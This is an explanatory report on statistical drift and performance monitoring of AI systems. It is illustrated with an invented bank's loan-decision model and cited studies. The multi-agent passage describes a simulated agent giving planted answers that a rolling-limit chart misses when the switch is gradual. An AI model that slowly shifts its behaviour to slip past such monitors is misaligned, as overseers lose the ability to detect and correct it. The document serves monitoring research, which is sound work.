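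A small λ makes the chart better at finding small changes that last, while a large λ makes it behave more like a Shewhart chart, and at λ = 1 the two are identical. The bank should not apply the run and trend rules to the moving average, because neighbouring averages share most of their data, so eight in a row on one side of the baseline is common even when nothing has changed.

### The cumulative sum

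The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up how far the scores have fallen short of the baseline. E. S. Page published it in 1954. For a fall, the sum after run i is

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + (μ − xᵢ) − K),

starting from C₀ = 0, and the chart signals when Cᵢ exceeds a limit H. The allowance K is a small shortfall that the bank ignores in every run. Because the sum cannot go below zero, a long period of good scores does not build up credit that could later hide a decline. A second sum, with xᵢ − μ in place of μ − xᵢ, looks for rises.

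*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* sets the allowance, K, at half the change that the organisation wants to detect quickly. To detect a lasting fall of one standard deviation, or about four files, the bank needs an allowance of 1.06 points. The chapter's example uses a limit of five standard deviations, which is 10.6 points for the bank.

In week one the shortfall of 1 point is smaller than the allowance, so the sum stays at zero. In week two the shortfall is 2 points, and the sum rises to 0.94. The table gives the rest.

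| Week | Score | Moving average | Its lower limit | Cumulative sum (limit 10.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 89.8% | 88.7% | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 89.4% | 88.4% | 0.94 |
| 3 | 87% | 89.0% | 88.2% | 2.88 |
| 4 | 88% | 88.8% | 88.1% | 3.82 |
| 5 | 86.5% | 88.3% | 88.0% | 6.26 |
| 6 | 87% | 88.0% | 88.0% | 8.20 |
| 7 | 86% | 87.6%, signals | 87.9% | 11.14, signals |

In week six the moving average stops just short of its limit, at 88.05% against 87.95%.

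The bank can also use the CUSUM to decide where to start its review. The sum last stood at zero in week one, so staff should first ask what happened between the first and second runs. The average score since then, 87.1%, estimates the system's new level. Both the timing and the level are rough estimates, because chance can make the sum leave zero earlier or later.

After a correction, the bank may want a more sensitive chart for a few weeks in case the correction failed. The textbook chapter describes a proposal by Lucas and Crosier to restart the sum at half its limit instead of at zero. If the bank had started the seven weeks at 5.3, the sum would have reached 11.5 in week five, two weeks earlier. If the correction worked, the allowance usually brings the sum back to zero within several runs.

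Choosing the allowance also means judging which changes matter. Zwetsloot and colleagues point out that the CUSUM is meant for detecting the smallest change considered important, and that most research on control charts rests on the mistaken assumption that every change deserves quick detection. A committee that cared only about falls of four points or more could set the allowance at 2. The sum in week seven would then be only 5.5, and with the same limit nobody would have to act.

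### Which chart for which change

On the bank's slow decline, the moving average, the CUSUM and the four-out-of-five rule all signal in the same week, and the basic Shewhart chart never does. The bank's first record shows a sudden fall instead, with the score varying between 87% and 93% for eight weeks and then dropping to 83%. A p-chart signals at once, but a CUSUM and a moving average kept from the first week of that record would not. After the drop, the CUSUM would be 7.9, short of its limit of 10.6, and the moving average would be 88.5%, above its lower limit of 87.9%.

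Both would signal a week later if the score stayed at 83%. If it went straight back to 90% and stayed near there, neither would signal. A week in which the system wrongly refuses many applicants matters to them even if the next week is normal, so the bank needs a chart that responds to a single bad run.

| Kind of change | Best choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden and large, or confined to one run | Shewhart chart | It judges the newest score undiluted by earlier ones |
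| Small and lasting | CUSUM or moving average | Small shortfalls accumulate, while ordinary variation partly cancels out |
| Gradual | CUSUM or moving average | The early shortfalls still count when the later ones arrive |

The supplementary rules for small, lasting shifts fall in between, since they use several scores but record only which side of a line each one is on. A lecture handout from Auburn University describes the CUSUM as primarily a tool for gradual shifts. Zwetsloot and colleagues support the common advice to run a Shewhart chart together with either a CUSUM or a moving average. That would be sensible for the bank and would add almost no work, because all the charts use the same weekly score.

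One series is not enough to show whether the moving average or the CUSUM is the better chart. In the textbook chapter's simulated example, the mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh value. The moving average signals at the tenth value, the CUSUM signals at the twelfth, and the Shewhart limits never signal. In the bank's series, the moving average does not signal before the CUSUM. The moving average is easier to explain to a committee because it is on the same scale as the score, while the CUSUM has a firmer theoretical basis for detecting a change of a chosen size.

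All these charts assume that runs vary independently around a stable baseline. If a high score one week makes another likely the next, for example because the vendor's servers go through busy and quiet months, the scores will stay on one side of the baseline for long stretches even if the system has not changed. Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that this produces many misleading signals. The usual remedy is to fit a model that predicts each score from earlier ones and chart the prediction errors, but that takes far more runs than the bank has.

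### Changes in the distribution of case scores

The charts above show one number per run. Lenders commonly use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether their mix of applicants has changed. It compares the distribution of case scores in two groups of applicants.

Staff first divide the baseline case scores into bins, often ten bins with a tenth of the applicants in each. They then count what share of the new applicants falls into each bin and calculate

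PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ/pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the baseline share in bin i, qᵢ is the new share and ln is the natural logarithm. Every term is zero or positive, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Two identical distributions therefore have a PSI of 0.

If each of the five lowest bins grows from 10% to 13% of applicants and each of the five highest shrinks from 10% to 7%, the population stability index (PSI) is 0.093. Each low bin contributes 0.03 × ln 1.3 = 0.0079, and each high bin contributes −0.03 × ln 0.7 = 0.0107.

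This is not a substantial change by the usual convention. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the bands as below 0.1 for no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 for a small change and anything higher for a substantial one. Other guides put the upper boundary at 0.2. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, for example, describes two distributions with a PSI of 0.2 as severely different. In the example, however, the share of applicants in the lower half of the baseline range has risen from 50% to 65%, which a lender would probably want to know.

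The thresholds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25 are rules of thumb that spread through the credit industry and then into general monitoring software. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, observes that lenders use them without considering how often they cause false alarms or miss changes. Both error rates depend heavily on the number of applicants.

Even two samples from the same population have slightly different shares in each bin. When the differences are small, the PSI is approximately Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²/pᵢ, a sum of squared chance deviations. For samples of N and M cases and B bins, it therefore behaves like

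(1/N + 1/M) × χ²,

where χ² is a random quantity that follows the chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom and has an average of B − 1. The table applies this to ten bins and an unchanged population.

| Cases on each side | Average PSI | Chance that it exceeds 0.1 | Value it exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.09 | About 35% | 0.17 |
| 500 | 0.036 | About 0.3% | 0.068 |
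| 10,000 | 0.0018 | Practically zero | 0.0034 |

With 200 applicants in each sample, a bank that follows the convention would investigate about a third of the time even if the population hadn't changed. With twenty bins instead of ten, the PSI for the same unchanged population would exceed 0.1 about 95% of the time. With 10,000 applicants in each sample, the bank could instead miss a real change. If two bins grow from 10% to 12% of applicants and two others shrink from 10% to 8%, the PSI is only 0.016. Under the convention, that counts as little change, but it is nearly five times the value in the last column and so very unlikely to be due to chance.

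*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* reports similar results by Du Pisanie and Visagie, in which the value needed to show a change falls as the sample grows and rises with the number of groups. Minitab tells users that the PSI tends to increase with sample size, so larger samples may call for larger thresholds. For an unchanged population, the opposite is true. A bank that raised its threshold for larger samples would make its test less sensitive when it had enough data to find small changes.

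The bank could instead calculate its threshold from the formula, for instance by choosing a value that an unchanged population would exceed 5% of the time. With very large samples, almost any real difference will exceed that threshold, so the bank would also need to test whether the change is big enough to matter. It should also compare separate groups of applicants, because two runs on the same 200 reference files give nearly identical case scores, and the formula would then greatly overstate how much the PSI should vary.

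Arize's *What Is Population Stability Index (PSI)?* cautions that the index is only as trustworthy as the definitions of its bins. An empty bin makes the PSI infinite or undefined, so staff have to merge it with another or add a small number to its share. The PSI also does not reflect the order of the bins, so applicants who move from one bin to the next add as much to it as applicants who move from the top bin to the bottom one.

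A test that uses the order of the scores can be more sensitive than the PSI. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of each group that lies below each possible case score and takes the largest gap. For two groups of 200, a gap of about 13.6 percentage points is significant at the 5% level. In the example where the lower half grew from 50% to 65%, the gap is at least 15 points, so the change would be significant. The PSI for the same change is 0.093, well below the 0.17 needed for significance.

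In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) list this test among several for comparing data from before and after a medical system enters service. They recommend the Anderson–Darling test for detecting changes in rare cases, and maximum mean discrepancy when there are many variables. They argue for testing first whether the data have changed and then, separately, whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount. Their position paper covers predictive models in medicine and excludes language models, but the distinction also suits lending, where a change in applicants may do no harm and a system can get worse while the distribution of its case scores stays the same.

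### A control chart for a group of agents

Some organisations now use several AI agents that exchange information and learn from one another. Such a group may have no agreed answers to score it against, and its behaviour may change for good reasons. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) adapts the Shewhart chart for such groups.

One method charts how the answers of a group of agents change over time. At each step, every agent gets the same questions, and its answers are converted into lists of numbers so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. The distances between these lists are used to place each agent at each moment on a common map. How far the whole group has moved between any two moments is then measured and reduced to a single value per step. The chart's limits are set a chosen number of standard deviations from that value's past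 average.

The past average can come from a fixed early period or from the most recent steps. To compare the two, Helm and colleagues simulated five agents answering 50 questions with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The correct answers to 40 questions stayed the same, while the answers to the other ten had a 4% chance of changing at each step. Each agent started with some of the answers and had to learn the rest by asking the other agents. Agents that never replaced an old answer soon got only about 20% of the changing questions right, no better than guessing.

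For agents that did update their answers, a chart with limits based on steps 100 to 300 signalled repeatedly, even though the agents were only keeping up with events. A chart with limits based on the latest 200 steps rarely signalled. When one agent began to give planted answers, this second chart signalled clearly if the switch was abrupt, but not if it was slow enough for the limits to shift with it.

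This is early evidence. Helm and colleagues ran the full simulation on a small scale. When they repeated it 100 times, they replaced the language model with a simple formula to save money. All the agents used the same model and could talk to each other, and the dishonest agent did not adapt to the monitoring. The theory behind the chart assumes that values at different steps are independent, which they acknowledge is false even in their own simulation. They also built the map from all the steps, including later ones, so an organisation watching a live system would have to fix the map using an early period and trust that period.

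Even then, a signal would show only that the group's answers had changed, not which agent was responsible or whether the answers had got better or worse. The hypothetical bank needs such a chart less, because its model does not learn between runs and its loan officers have agreed on the right answers. The bank can keep its limits fixed until someone deliberately changes the system.

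## Setting thresholds: false alarms and missed changes

Whichever chart the bank uses, it has to choose how wide to set the limits. The usual choice is three standard deviations, but that width depends only on how much the score varies, not on how much damage a fall would do.

### What noise can explain and what does harm

The bank needs a noise limit and a harm limit, but people often use one number for both. The noise limit is the furthest the score is likely to move by chance while the system stays the same. Staff calculate it from past runs, and it moves closer to the baseline as the reference set grows. The harm limit is the lowest true accuracy the bank can accept. People have to set it by judgment, and it does not depend on the size of the reference set.

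Suppose the invented bank decides 1,000 live applications a week, and its risk committee will not accept an accuracy below 87%. If live applications are as difficult as the reference files, a fall from 90% to 87% means 30 more wrong decisions a week. With 200 reference files, the noise limit is 83.6%, three standard deviations below 90%. A system whose accuracy had fallen to 87% would still score above that limit, and so look normal on the chart, in about 91% of weeks.

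With 5,000 files, by contrast, the noise limit rises to 88.7%. A system with a true accuracy of 88.5% would fall below it in most weeks, although the committee considers 88.5% acceptable. The two limits coincide at 900 files.

Dolin and colleagues recommend a test for lost performance in which the tolerated fall sets the harm limit. In medicine, they want it to reflect a clinically meaningful loss. For the bank it is 3 points, from the usual 90% to 87%. With 200 files, the system's score would have to fall to about 83% before staff could be reasonably confident (at the 5% level) that its true accuracy was below 87%. To be equally confident that it was above 87%, they would need a score of about 91%. The usual 90% lies between these two scores, so one normal run proves neither harm nor safety. The committee should decide in advance whether someone has to prove harm or safety.

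### Average run length

For a Shewhart chart, the average run length is 1 divided by the chance of an alarm in any one run. If scores follow the normal distribution, an unchanged system crosses the limits in 0.27% of runs, so its average run length is 1/0.0027, or 370. If the mean score falls by one standard deviation, the lower limit is only two standard deviations away, so the chance of an alarm rises to 2.28% per run and the average run length drops to 44.

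The CUSUM and the moving average carry information from one run to the next, so staff need software or published tables to work out the average run lengths for these methods. JMP, a maker of statistical software, gives a worked example for a CUSUM in which the average run length is 465.44 runs when nothing has changed and 10.38 runs after a change. These figures match the standard values for the settings in the table.

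| Method | Average runs to a false alarm | Average runs to an alarm after a fall of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Shewhart chart, limits at 3σ | 370 | 44 |
| Shewhart chart with all the Western Electric rules | About 92 | About 9 |
| Moving average (λ = 0.2, L = 3, settled limits) | About 560 | About 11 |
| CUSUM (allowance 0.5σ, limit 5σ) | 465 | 10 |
| The bank's fixed threshold of 85% | About 105 | About 11 |

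The first four rows assume that scores are independent and normally distributed, and that the baseline is known exactly, which it is not for a bank with few runs. The last row uses the binomial distribution and counts only decreases.

For the bank, a fall of one standard deviation is a drop in accuracy from 90% to 87.9%. The basic Shewhart chart would take ten months on average to detect it. The Western Electric rules reduce that to nine weeks but give a false alarm about every 21 months. The CUSUM is almost as fast and gives a false alarm only about once in nine years. The bank's fixed threshold is about as fast as the CUSUM but gives more than four times as many false alarms.

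Actual waits vary widely around these averages. An unchanged system on a Shewhart chart still has a 13% chance of a false alarm in its first year of weekly runs. After the fall to 87.9%, one in ten waits for an alarm would last about 100 weeks or longer.

Researchers mostly compare charts that average 200 or 370 runs before a false alarm. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise practitioners to base this figure on the consequences of false alarms and missed changes. They cite a project on mosquito counts linked to dengue, which set the average time between false alarms at ten years, or 10 runs for yearly data and 120 for monthly data. The bank should also measure the time between false alarms in calendar time. If it switched from weekly to daily runs and kept its threshold at 85%, it would get a false alarm about every three and a half months instead of every two years.

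Zwetsloot and colleagues also warn that researchers often assume in published comparisons that the change happens in the first run. Some methods do well under that assumption but badly when the change comes later, as it usually does in practice.

### How false alarms multiply

A bank usually monitors more than one indicator, and each one adds false alarms. Suppose it also tracks the score for each loan product, region and type of applicant, 50 indicators in all, and checks each one weekly against limits at three standard deviations. If nothing changes, it should expect 50 × 52 × 0.0027, or about seven, false alarms a year. Related indicators tend to cross their limits together, so these false alarms may come in clusters that look like a real change.

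The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To return the combined rate for all 50 indicators to 0.27% a week, the bank would have to widen each limit to about four standard deviations. A Shewhart chart would then take about 16 years on average, instead of ten months, to detect a fall of one standard deviation in a single indicator.

The bank has less drastic options. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that limit the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false, as new tests arrive. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend ranking the signals so that staff deal with the most critical ones first. The bank could also drop indicators that nobody would act on.

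Simple rules can cause false alarms just as easily. Many managers would investigate after three falls in a row, a pattern that involves four consecutive scores. If the system has not changed, all 24 possible orders of those scores are equally likely (ignoring ties), and one of them is a steady fall. A year of 52 runs contains 49 groups of four consecutive scores, so the rule would fire about twice a year on an unchanged system, or about 100 times across 50 indicators.

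The share of alarms that are right also depends on how often the system really changes. Suppose one run in 100 follows a real change, and the bank uses a test that detects 50% of real changes and gives a false alarm in 5% of runs without one. In 1,000 runs, the test detects 5 of the 10 real changes and gives about 50 false alarms in the other 990, so only about 9% of its alarms are right.

Limits at three standard deviations work much better for large changes. They detect half of all falls of three standard deviations in the first run, and about 65% of those alarms would be right. The bank can also consider recent events when it interprets an alarm. If 30% of the vendor's new versions change the system's accuracy, an alarm from the weaker test straight after a release is right about 81% of the time, so the same score deserves more attention then than in other weeks.

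### Alarm fatigue

People who have seen too many false alarms may stop responding to the real ones. Baudin (2024), in *True And False Alarms in Quality Control*, argues that successful quality control makes this more likely. In his example, a factory measures 1,000 parts a day and at first gets 100 true alarms and 2.7 false ones. Engineers remove the causes of the true alarms, and a year later there are only five a day, but still 2.7 false ones. The ratio of true to false alarms has dropped from 37 to less than 2. Baudin thinks such a low ratio destroys the alarms' credibility, and that thresholds should therefore depend on how good the process already is.

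His rates are assumptions, and he does not measure how workers react. His argument makes the danger plausible but does not show how large it is. The bank can collect its own evidence by recording how long staff take to open each review and how many alarms they close without looking at any files. If both figures rise after a series of false alarms, the bank probably has a problem.

### A simulated month of monitoring

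Singh (2026), in the ICLR 2026 machine learning workshop paper *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested how often common methods give false alarms when they run every day. He used about 30,000 records from a public dataset on adults' incomes, with 14 features such as age. On each of 30 simulated days, he drew a batch of 50 to 500 records from the same data and compared it with the reference data. Nothing had changed, so every alarm was false. In a second experiment, he gradually raised the ages over ten days, by 5 to 20 years in total. He repeated everything with five random seeds.

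The five detectors were the PSI with a threshold of 0.2, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, maximum mean discrepancy, least-squares density difference (which estimates the gap between two distributions) and adversarial validation (which trains a classifier to tell new records from old ones).

| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, with 50 records a day | With 200 | With 500 | Days with an alarm after a shift of 5 years | After 20 years |
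|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 1.6 | 0 | 40% | 84% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| Density difference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 8% | 74% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0% | 46% |

The PSI gave a false alarm every day with 50 records, on 12 days out of 30 with 150, and on none with 300 or more. The formula for the index predicts this effect of small samples. Maximum mean discrepancy gave among the fewest false alarms but missed every shift, so a low false alarm count alone doesn't show that a detector works well. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test had the best balance between false alarms and missed shifts. It first detected the largest shift after two days on average and the smallest after about seven.

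Singh also concludes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduces false alarms, but his tables do not support this. The false-alarm counts are identical with and without the correction for every batch size. They are also surprisingly low, since a single test at the 5% level should give a false alarm on 1.5 days in 30, and 14 independent tests, one for each feature, on about 15. He gives the corrected level for 14 features as 0.007, but 0.05/14 is 0.0036. His study provides useful evidence about the PSI and batch size, on one dataset with artificial changes, but little about what the correction achieves.

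Detectors that track a model's errors can have the same problem. In the benchmark in *What Changed?* (2026), two common ones, DDM and EDDM, gave false alarms on unchanged data at every setting tried. A third, Page–Hinkley, stopped giving false alarms only at a threshold where it missed every change in one of the test series.

### Tests that allow repeated looks

An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if staff use it once. If they repeat it weekly on fresh data for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 93%. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) reports a similar result for a simulated language-model system that needed a new certificate after each of 100 updates. Testing at the full 5% each time gave a 99.2% probability of an alarm or a failed certificate. When the designers divided the 5% among the tests, the error rate stayed within 5%.

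Control charts also have this problem. They will eventually give a false alarm, and the average run length is only a measure of how long that usually takes. Other tests, called always-valid tests, work like a series of bets and limit the chance of ever giving a false alarm, however often anyone checks.

Suppose loan officers check a sample of live decisions, and the bank tolerates an error rate of 10%. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each decision being wrong. After t decisions, the gambler has

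Mₜ = ∏ (1 + λᵢ(zᵢ − ε)),

where zᵢ is 1 if decision i is wrong and 0 if it is right, ε is the tolerated error rate and λᵢ is the size of the bet. The gambler has to choose λᵢ before seeing the result. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use this formula to monitor models in service.

With ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.556, each wrong decision multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5, and each right one by 0.944. If 10% of decisions are wrong, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.944 = 1, so the game is fair. If fewer are wrong, the gambler loses on average. Steady winnings are therefore evidence that the error rate is above 10%.

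Ville's inequality gives a threshold for the alarm. In a fair or losing game that starts with 1 unit, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching 20 would finish with more than 1 unit on average, which is impossible in such a game. A bank that raises an alarm when the total reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, even if staff check the total after every case.

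Now suppose the error rate is really 15%. The logarithm of the money grows by an average of 0.15 × ln 1.5 + 0.85 × ln 0.9444 = 0.0122 per case. The logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so the gambler needs about 245 cases to reach the threshold, or slightly more because the last win usually overshoots it. If officers check 50 decisions a week, that takes about five weeks. The wait varies widely: roughly one time in five it would be shorter than 100 cases, and nearly as often it would be longer than 400. A conventional test with 5% false alarms and an 80% chance of detection needs about 250 cases, but staff may look at the result only once, at the end.

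The cases have to be new, because the guarantee requires that the next decision has at most a 10% chance of being wrong, given everything that came before. Staff already know which files in the reference set the system usually gets wrong, so a gambler could win by betting on errors in those files.

A late change takes longer to detect. If 25 of the first 245 decisions are wrong, the gambler's money shrinks to 0.09. If the error rate then rises to 15%, the gambler needs about 445 more cases to reach 20, because he must first win back the earlier losses. The monitor in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) reduces this delay by dividing the starting money among many bets that begin at different times. The combined bets still satisfy Ville's inequality.

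Another remedy is to restart the bet regularly, much as the CUSUM never goes below zero. The bank then gives up the limit on the chance of ever having a false alarm and controls the average run length instead. It must also consider further false alarms once monitoring restarts after the first alarm. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) sets out a stricter condition that limits the rate of false alarms over any period. If the bank allowed one per 100 runs under that condition, the third false alarm would come, on average, no earlier than run 300.

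### Detecting only harmful changes

Timans and colleagues tested their betting method on images, satellite photographs and data from a ship's engine, with a tolerated error rate of 10% and at most a 10% chance of a false alarm. They based the size of each bet on the errors so far. A simple running average of the errors followed the true error rate well but gave too many false alarms. The betting method stayed within the false-alarm limit and detected real changes faster than the other methods that did so, but more slowly than the running average.

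They applied the test to many possible cut-offs at once, but the guarantee covers each cut-off separately. A bank with 50 indicators would have the same problem. It could apply the Bonferroni correction by raising the alarm threshold from 20 to 1,000, which would increase the average wait in the example from 245 cases to about 565.

An error rate measures harm directly, but some monitors respond to any change in the data, which can cause false alarms. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a survey of medical spending and had it predict a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. After 500 cases, they changed the mix of people in a way that made the predictions slightly more reliable. A standard betting monitor still raised an alarm. The researchers' own method did not, because it gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones and raises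 an alarm only if the new results still look unusual.

Prinster and colleagues compared how quickly their method and an earlier one that tracks errors directly detect harmful changes. When the chance of ever giving a false alarm was set at 1%, their method took an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases to detect the change on three datasets, and the earlier one took 537, 603 and 803. This advantage depends heavily on the type of guarantee. When they instead set the average run length to 20,000 cases, their method took 102, 156 and 143 cases, and the best version of the earlier one took 111, 154 and 193. They have since corrected a theorem that lacked an assumption, and they say the correction does not affect these experiments.

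### When the guarantee does not hold

Always-valid tests reliably limit false alarms only when their assumptions hold. Many assume exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases carries no information. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, attached such a test to a system that corrects forecasts while it runs. On artificial data that met the assumption, at most 1 of 60 runs gave an alarm. On five real data series, all 135 runs did. A valid 5% test should give a false alarm in at most about 7 of those runs.

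Some of the real series may have changed, but Han and Qu also ran the complete system on artificial data without any change, and all 60 runs gave an alarm. The system learned from its own errors, and consecutive scores shared almost all their data, so the scores were not exchangeable. On the weather data, the automatic response to the alarms made one bad forecast about 12 times worse than it would have been without the monitor. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) reports similar failures, with alarms in all 180 series.

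The results are better where the assumptions hold. In *What Changed?*, a betting test had no false alarms but took 20% longer to detect changes. The bank's test relies on a weaker assumption than exchangeability, but a few bad weeks on the vendor's servers could still violate it, even if the long-run error rate were 10%. Before relying on the test, staff should run it on several months of past decisions in which reviewers found no change, and count the alarms. Han and Qu recommend publishing such counts alongside any claim that a monitor is always valid.

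### Letting costs set the threshold

None of these methods determines how many false alarms are too many. SAS, another maker of statistical software, lists three ways to design a CUSUM: by average run length, by error probabilities or by cost. The first two still require somebody to choose the numbers. The third derives them from a simple rule, which applies to any kind of alarm. The bank should review the system when

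probability of a real change × loss avoided > cost of the review.

Suppose accuracy has fallen to 87%, so the bank makes 30 extra wrong decisions a week. If each one costs $200 and a prompt review stops the problem four weeks earlier, the review avoids a loss of $24,000. If the review costs $3,000, it is worthwhile when the probability of a real change is above 3,000/24,000, or 12.5%. An alarm that is right 9% of the time does not justify the review, but the same alarm after a vendor's release does, because it is then right 81% of the time. Running the 200 files again might cost only $20, so it is worth doing even when a real change is very unlikely.

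Whether the alarm justifies a review depends on whose losses the bank counts. An applicant wrongly refused a loan may lose a car or a job, but neither loss appears in the bank's accounts. If counting these losses doubles the total loss from a wrong decision, the required probability drops to 6.25%, and the alarm that is right 9% of the time now justifies a review.

The bank can estimate the cost of a review only if the trigger already names the action and the person responsible. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) want operators to set up such a trigger for each safety requirement before they give an AI system more freedom.

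Nobody knows exactly what a wrong loan decision costs, and the probability of a real change is just as uncertain. A bank that adopts a threshold of three standard deviations or a fixed 85% has also made a judgement about these costs, without writing it down. If the bank records the figures, the committee can debate them, and someone who represents the applicants can object that $200 is too low.

The bank often doesn't need exact figures either. If a review could avoid a loss of anywhere from $10,000 to $60,000, the required probability lies between 5% and 30%. An alarm that is right 65% of the time therefore justifies a review even at the low end of the loss estimate, while 2% is too low even at the high end. The bank needs a more exact estimate only for alarms that are right between 5% and 30% of the time, and for those it can start with a cheap repeat run. For rare but very serious harm,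 the range may be too wide to be useful, and the committee will then have to set a harm limit directly. For ordinary errors, the bank can replace its guesses after a year or two with the actual cost of its reviews and how often they found a real change.

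## What a small number of runs can and cannot show

A bank that counts how often its reviews found a real change learns nothing about the changes its charts missed. The number missed depends on both the number of cases in each run and the number of runs, which are easy to confuse. Every score is imprecise when runs have too few cases, and the bank doesn't know what a normal score looks like if it has too few runs.

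### Too few cases in a run

Suppose the invented bank cuts its reference set from 200 files to 20 to save money. It keeps its limits at three standard deviations, so an unchanged system still falls below the lower limit in 0.2% to 0.3% of runs. Then the system's true accuracy drops from 90% to 85%.

With 200 files, a run signals if the system matches 167 or fewer. At 85% accuracy this happens in about 30% of runs, so the bank waits just over three weeks on average. With 20 files, the standard deviation of the score rises from 2.1 points to 6.7, and a run signals only if the system gets at least seven files wrong. At 85% accuracy this happens in about 2% of runs, so the average wait is 46 weeks.

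The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real change of a given size. Statisticians also choose a power, usually 80%, and calculate the smallest change the test will detect that often.

| Files per run | Lower limit | Chance that one run detects a fall from 90% to 85% | Fall that one run detects 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 69.9% | 2% | 32 points |
| 50 | 77.3% | 6% | 18 points |
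| 200 | 83.6% | 30% | 9 points |
| 1,000 | 87.2% | 97% | 4 points |

The drops in the last column are larger than the gap between the baseline and the limit. If the system's accuracy fell exactly to the limit, about half its scores would still be above that limit.

The bank needs roughly four times as many files to halve the smallest fall it can detect. Running the system on them takes little effort, but experienced loan officers have to agree on the right answer for each one. The table uses the binomial formula, so it somewhat overstates the smallest detectable fall for a fixed set of files, whose scores vary less than the formula assumes.

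### Too few runs

Some questions need more runs, however many files each run contains. Suppose the bank tests whether its score is declining with the Mann–Kendall test, which uses only the order of the scores. Four different scores can come in 24 orders, all equally likely if nothing has changed. The two most extreme are a fall every time and a rise every time. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/24, or 8.3%, so even scores of 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% would not be significant at the 5% level.

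If the bank had decided before seeing the scores to look only for falls, the p-value would be 1/24, or 4.2%, but it cannot make that choice afterwards. With five runs, the two-sided p-value is 1.7% if every score is lower than the one before, but a single pair of scores in the wrong order raises it to 8.3%. The seven scores in the bank's second record, which fall from 89% to 86% with two small rises along the way, give a p-value of about 2.5%.

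A few runs without a failure are also weak evidence. If a system fails in a share q of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − q)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, makes this chance 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After ten runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 26%. A system that fails one time in four would have about a 6% chance of passing all ten. After a year of 52 clean weekly runs, the bound is still 5.6%, and the bank would need 299 clean runs, or almost six years of them, to bring it down to 1%. For more than about 30 clean runs, 3/n is a good approximation of the bound, where n is the number of runs.

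To approve a new version of the vendor's model, the bank required only two runs in which accuracy did not fall below the 85% threshold. Two clean runs are compatible with a version that falls below it up to 78% of the time, and a version with a true accuracy of 85% would pass about 30% of the time. The bank would learn more from the scores themselves, because two runs of 200 files contain 400 decisions and a pass or fail result discards most of that information.

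The limits on a control chart also depend on how many runs the bank used to estimate them. With normally distributed scores, a Shewhart chart averages 370 runs between false alarms only if its limits are correct. A bank that estimates the standard deviation from past runs can get limits that are much too narrow or wide. In the table, one bank in ten would average fewer runs between false alarms than the first figure, and one in ten would average more than the second.

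| Runs in the baseline | Average runs to a false alarm, lowest tenth of banks | Average runs to a false alarm, highest tenth of banks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Below 18 | Above 12,000 |
| 20 | Below 53 | Above 3,000 |
| 30 | Below 76 | Above 2,000 |
| 300 | Below 220 | Above 620 |

With 20 baseline runs, one bank might get a false alarm every year and another every 58 years, although both followed the same instructions. The second bank would also miss most real changes. Neither bank can tell from its baseline which of these situations it is in. The false alarm figures ignore errors in the estimated average, which make false alarms somewhat more frequent.

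In 1993, the statistician Charles Quesenberry recommended collecting about 300 observations before treating the limits of an individuals chart as permanent. At one run a week, that takes almost six years. Later researchers looked for ways to use fewer. In 2013, for example, Axel Gandy and Jan Terje Kvaløy proposed adjusting the limits so that the false-alarm rate stays within its target with a chosen probability. For 20 baseline runs and a probability of 90%, this widens the limits from three estimated standard deviations to at least 3.8, which makes real changes harder to detect.

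### A public tracker with 50 tasks a day

A public test of Anthropic's Claude Code has both problems. Every day Marginlab, which describes itself as independent of AI developers, gives Claude Code 50 software repair tasks from the SWE-Bench-Pro benchmark and records how many it solves. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the company began after Anthropic admitted in September 2025 that faults had made its models' answers worse. *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, by qwesr123, quotes Marginlab as saying that it always tests the latest release of Claude Code. A change in the score can therefore come from the product as well as the model.

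In late January 2026 the tracker labelled a fall in the pass rate over the past month as statistically significant. Reports at the time gave a baseline of 58% and a pass rate of 54% over 655 trials, each a single attempt at one task.

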